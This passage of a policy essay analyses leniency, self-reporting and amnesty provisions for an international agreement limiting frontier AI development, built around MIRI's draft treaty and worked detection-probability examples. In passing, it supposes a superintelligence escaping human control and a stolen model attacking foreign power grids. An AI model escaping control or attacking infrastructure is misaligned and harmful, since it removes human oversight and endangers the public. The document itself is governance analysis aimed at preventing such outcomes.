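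Another provision of the draft makes confession riskier by presuming that anyone who develops AI above the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. A government that admitted to an oversized training run would be admitting to the most serious offense in the agreement, even if a company had only miscounted the run's operations.

Other work on AI agreements focuses on different problems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss verification and self-reporting but not enforcement. The self-reports they describe are mostly declarations, such as a list of a country's chips, which inspectors then check. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds two main ideas about enforcement in the literature. Parties could respond to a violation with sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security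 Council, or they could hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and shut it down by withholding them. Finke assumes the keys won't exist, so great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### When would a government confess?

The reporting condition from the first section can also apply to a government. Let F be the sanctions and other formal penalties the government would face if caught, L the trust and secrets it would lose through exposure, and V the value of continuing its secret program. If the probability of detection is p, the government confesses when the reduced penalty s is at most pF − (1 − p)(L + V).

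Suppose F is 100 and L + V is 60:

| Detection probability | Highest penalty the government would accept for confessing |
|---|---|
| 20% | none (−28) |
| 37.5% | 0 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 80% | 68 |

If the chance of detection is 20%, even immunity would not give the government reason to confess, because it would still lose 60 by confessing and an average of 32 by staying silent. Immunity starts to work when the chance reaches 37.5%. At 50%, the government would confess even if it faced a penalty of up to 20.

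Leniency therefore depends on verification. If an agreement relied on confessions because inspections were politically too difficult, governments would confess to few serious violations. Those with the most valuable secret programs would have the most to lose by admitting to them.

Leniency can in turn help verification. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 "challenge inspections", meaning inspections of suspected sites, in any one country each year. If inspectors suspect 60 sites in a country, they can visit a third of them that year. If the government comes forward about 30 of those sites and opens them to separate visits, the inspectors can use their challenge inspections to check two-thirds of the other 30. The government then has more reason to report any violations at the remaining sites too, because inspectors are more likely to find them.

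The draft requires the Executive Council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The chance of detecting either country's violations would then depend mostly on foreign intelligence and whistleblowers. The version of *Article X* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires only a majority, which would remove the veto if the council had at least three members.

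If Finke is right that reputation matters most, F is small for a great power and waiving it achieves little. With F at 20 and L + V still at 60, immunity makes confessing worthwhile only if the detection probability is at least 75%. Other governments could do more by reducing L. Suppose L, the lost trust, is 40 of the 60, and a prompt confession loses only half as much trust as getting caught. The total loss from confessing with immunity is then 40, so confessing is worthwhile if the detection probability is at least 50%. The IAEA Board did something like this when it thanked Romania's new government for its admission.

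### A possible leniency clause

MIRI's draft has no leniency clause. The clause below is a new proposal that borrows some parts from that draft and from the programs in earlier sections.

| Element | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Who may report | Any party, for its own violations, those of a previous government, and those of companies under its jurisdiction |
| Deadline | 72 hours after a responsible official has good reason to suspect a violation |
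| Marker | A short notice secures the reporting date if a full account follows within 30 days |
| Cutoff | Relief shrinks sharply once the technical body or another party has raised a specific concern about the activity |
| Full disclosure | The account covers the chips, code, data and people involved, everyone who received a copy of the model, and related violations |
| Stopping | The party halts the activity immediately, without waiting for the deadline |
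| Inspection | Inspectors get access within 24 hours, without a council vote, and the visit doesn't count toward the annual limit |
| What the party is spared | Some or all of the sanctions and loss of rights |
| What the party still loses | Models, research results and chips gained through the violation |
| Cancellation | The full penalty returns if the party hid a significant part of the violation |

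The duty to halt and the 24-hour access come from MIRI's draft. The marker comes from antitrust, and the loss of gains comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy. The cancellation rule is a response to Libya's hidden chemical weapons.

MIRI's draft already legally requires reporting of oversized training runs, so the leniency clause has to grant relief even for mandatory reports.

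The deadline for self-reporting should run from the moment anyone supervising the activity had reason to suspect a violation. If it depended only on what the office that deals with inspectors knew, a government could keep a military program secret from that office, which could then truthfully claim to have known nothing. A government that misses the deadline by a few days should receive less leniency, but still some, because a government with nothing to gain from reporting would keep quiet.

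The party has to stop at once because training can be fast. Scher and colleagues estimate that a data center with the computing power of 100,000 H100s could reach the banned size in less than three hours. One with 10,000 would need a little more than a day, and one with 1,000 about 12 days. If a government could keep training until its notice was due, it might finish the model before then.

The cutoff is harder to apply to states than to companies. A rival's intelligence agency may have known about a violation for months and kept quiet to protect its sources, as American and British agencies did for a time with Libya. It could then claim that the confession came too late. One solution is to count only formally raised concerns that identify a particular site or activity. A party that wanted to keep its evidence secret could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its evidence file, which proves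 that the file existed on that date without revealing its contents.

Taking away what a government gained by breaking the agreement will sometimes be impossible. Inspectors can watch it delete a model, but they can't be sure that no copy remains, and researchers can't unlearn a better training method. Extra monitoring of the people and facilities involved should therefore continue even if the government receives immunity. The monitoring is meant to protect the other parties, so it shouldn't count as a penalty that a confession removes.

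### How much relief?

A government with a deliberate, valuable program needs a larger discount before it will confess than one that made an honest mistake. But it also seems natural to give more relief for honest mistakes than for deliberate violations, for quick reports than slow ones, and for harmless violations than damaging ones. MIRI's draft applies a similar principle when it requires national penalties for researchers to be proportionate to the severity of the violation. The table shows the lowest detection probability at which each discount works, with F at 100. An honest mistake might have an L + V of 10, since the government has no secret program to give up and less shame in admitting the mistake.

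| Discount | Honest mistake (L + V = 10) | Deliberate program (L + V = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 32% | 53% |
| 50% | 55% | 69% |
| 25% | 77% | 84% |

If the detection probability is 60%, a 50% discount would lead governments to report honest mistakes but not secret programs. To get reports of both, the agreement would need to offer a discount of at least 64% for deliberate violations. Grading strictly by intent could therefore leave the most important violations hidden.

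A better arrangement might give the most weight to speed. A government that reports an honest mistake on time would receive immunity. One that promptly reports a deliberate violation would receive a large discount on its penalty, perhaps 75%, but lose everything it gained from the violation. Once someone had raised a specific concern, a government reporting either kind of violation would receive only a 25% discount. These percentages are illustrative, and negotiators would have to adjust them to how well inspections worked.

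If serious harm always disqualified a government from leniency, governments would have the least reason to report when other countries most needed a warning. The agreement could instead reduce the discount only for harm that the government could have prevented by reporting sooner. For example, a government that discovered on Monday that a stolen model was attacking foreign power grids would keep its discount if it warned other countries that day, but would lose part of the discount if it waited until Friday.

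The leniency clause could also suspend the presumption that unauthorized development is intended to produce superintelligence, for a party that reports itself, stops the development and admits inspectors. A government that fears military action might value this more than relief from sanctions.

### An amnesty when the agreement enters into force

An AI agreement would create many violators on its first day, because governments and companies already own large numbers of undeclared chips. MIRI's draft gives parties 120 days to register every covered cluster and move it into a monitored facility. Parties would then have to update the register at least every 90 days.

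The initial 120 days work as a grace period, but they may be too short for small clusters. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. They expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 to take up to two years. An honest government would therefore probably be in violation on day 121. If it faced a penalty for every cluster it found later, it would have a reason to stop looking.

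An amnesty could deal with this by closing in stages. The offer would last 120 days for clusters above 100 H100-equivalents. It would last two years for smaller clusters, provided the government declared each one soon after finding it. The draft already forbids parties from splitting large clusters into small ones to avoid the rules. Scher and colleagues warn that a staged process may give states more opportunities to hide chips, so inspections should begin on the first day of the amnesty.

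For many owners, declaring their chips would also reveal an earlier breach of American export controls, and possibly the names of suppliers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. MIRI's draft doesn't address this problem. The United States could promise not to use the declarations as evidence against owners, while still prosecuting smugglers with other evidence. Smugglers could compete for the immunity that goes to the first participant to report.

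Owners also need to know what will happen to the chips they declare. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy them, or let owners keep using them in monitored facilities, perhaps with subsidized electricity. Suppose a company owns 64 H100s, worth about $2 million at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. The fine for hiding them is $1 million, and the chance of discovery is 30%. If the government confiscates all the chips it learns about, hiding them costs an average of 0.3 × $3 million = $900,000, while declaring them costs $2 million. If the company can instead keep the chips it declares and pay $300,000 to move them, declaring costs less than hiding.

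Governments would need a different offer for past training runs, because a run that ended before the agreement took effect broke no rule in it and there is no penalty to waive. But a government might still hide a powerful military model for fear of losing it. MIRI's draft lets people keep using older models and limits how much further those models can be trained, partly because developers have released many of them to the public. It doesn't require parties to declare those models. However, Scher and colleagues imagine a possible earlier stage of cooperation in which the United States and China confidentially disclose the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their most consequential systems each year.

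The agreement could let a government keep an older model under monitoring if it declared the model before a deadline. A government that hid the model would lose it and face penalties. The offer should cover only models trained before a date in the past, such as the day negotiations became public. If it covered everything up to the day the agreement took effect, governments would have a reason to train as much as possible in the final months. Research on tax amnesties suggests that an offer works better if people expect detection to improve and don't expect another amnesty.

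An amnesty can't replace the search for hidden chips. Scher and colleagues expect some owners to refuse any voluntary scheme, and expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips even if both take part. A declaration reassures a rival only if inspectors can check it and would probably notice if it were incomplete.

### Without an accomplice to fear

Unlike a cartel member, a government with a secret data center usually has no partner that might confess first. If it does have one, for example because another country hosts its chips, the agreement could give more relief to whichever government reports first. In most cases, however, the pressure to confess would have to come from people inside the program.

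Scher and colleagues expect that even a carefully compartmentalized state project would involve many people. If 200 people know about a program, and each has an independent 0.3% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 45% chance that at least one does. In the example with F at 100 and L + V at 60, that risk alone is enough for a government offered immunity to report itself, and it would still do so with a penalty of up to 12.

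Real people's decisions aren't independent, and fear might keep everyone in a workforce from informing. The protections in MIRI's draft also depend partly on the government whose secrets the informant reveals. Asylum abroad is more reliable, but only for those who can leave. Scher and colleagues mention payments as another incentive, but note that people might see this as paying citizens to betray their own countries. In states that watch their employees closely, whistleblowers are therefore a weaker substitute for accomplices, and detection has to rely more on intelligence.

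### Rivals and broken promises

A rival could use a government's admission to justify sanctions, discredit that government or copy its methods. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles even to sharing warnings. MIRI's draft would make confessing riskier, because the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. If China confessed to a forbidden training run, the United States would receive everything China submitted.

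The leniency clause could make an exception by having inspectors examine the code and data on site, as the draft already provides for approved training runs, without taking any of it away. They would tell the other parties how large the training run was, whether it had stopped and what the model could do, but not how to build the model. The United States and China might resist any exception, since their trust in the system depends on their own access to information. Including American and Chinese inspectors in the team would give each country some assurance without giving it the files. Some technical tools could also let one country test another's model without seeing its inner workings, but Scher and Thiergart caution that current chips may not be secure enough against a determined state.

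Even a confidential confession is risky if the other parties can break their promise of leniency, and no court could force them to keep it. Suppose a government is offered immunity but thinks there is a 30% chance that the others will impose the full penalty of 100 anyway. Confessing then carries an expected penalty of 30. With a detection probability of 50%, the government would accept an expected penalty of at most 20, so it stays silent. If the chance of a broken promise falls to 10%, the expected penalty falls to 10 and the government confesses.

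The Executive Council in MIRI's draft is poorly suited to making this promise. Its decisions require consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. If leniency needed the council's approval, the United States and China could each block it for the other. If the council instead had to agree to withhold leniency, the confessing country could block that. A small panel from other parties could decide whether a report met the conditions, and relief would follow automatically if it did. The United States and China would have to give up their vetoes over the panel in advance. They might accept this because neither knows which of them will need leniency first.

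The parties could also exchange disclosure for relief in steps. A government might identify the site in return for a suspension of sanctions, then hand over the chips in return for a permanent end to them. If the others broke their promise after the first step, the government would not yet have revealed everything. This limits the harm from betrayal but slows disclosure, so it suits old violations better than urgent dangers.

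Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a country from taking action it considers necessary for its own security, which limits any promise of leniency. A leniency clause could bar the use of force against a party that has stopped its violation and let inspectors in, but a frightened rival might ignore it. The clause is most believable for violations that leave the rival in no immediate danger.

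### Quick breaches and lasting harm

A government might plan to break the agreement, learn what it wanted and then confess. If F is 100, L + V is 60 and the chance of detection is 50%, the expected loss from a violation is 80 without leniency and 60 with immunity. A government that expects to gain knowledge worth 70, which nobody can take back, would therefore violate the agreement if offered immunity. A reduced penalty of 20 would keep the expected loss at 80, so the government would comply. Deliberate violations should therefore carry some penalty even after a prompt confession, and a second one within several years should earn little or no relief.

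A government could also try to escape the penalty by withdrawing from the agreement. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice and the removal or disabling of large chip clusters, which makes withdrawal an unattractive alternative to confessing. Finke recommends four months' notice, so that parties can respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. A shorter notice period would make it more important to state that penalties for earlier violations still apply after withdrawal.

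Penalties and confessions can't undo some harms. If a government publishes a dangerous model, people around the world can copy it within hours. If it built a superintelligence that escaped human control, reduced sanctions would be irrelevant. To avoid such harms, MIRI's draft sets its limits well below the level Scher and colleagues consider dangerous, so that most violations would be discovered while there was still time to respond. Leniency is useful for these earlier violations.

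When a disaster may already be under way, the agreement should let a government warn other countries before it confesses in full. The government could send a short alert through a channel like the one that the United States and China are setting up, with a promise that nobody will use the alert as evidence against it. The full account and the decision about penalties could follow. Other countries would learn what they needed to protect themselves, and the government wouldn't have to work out what punishment it might face before warning them.
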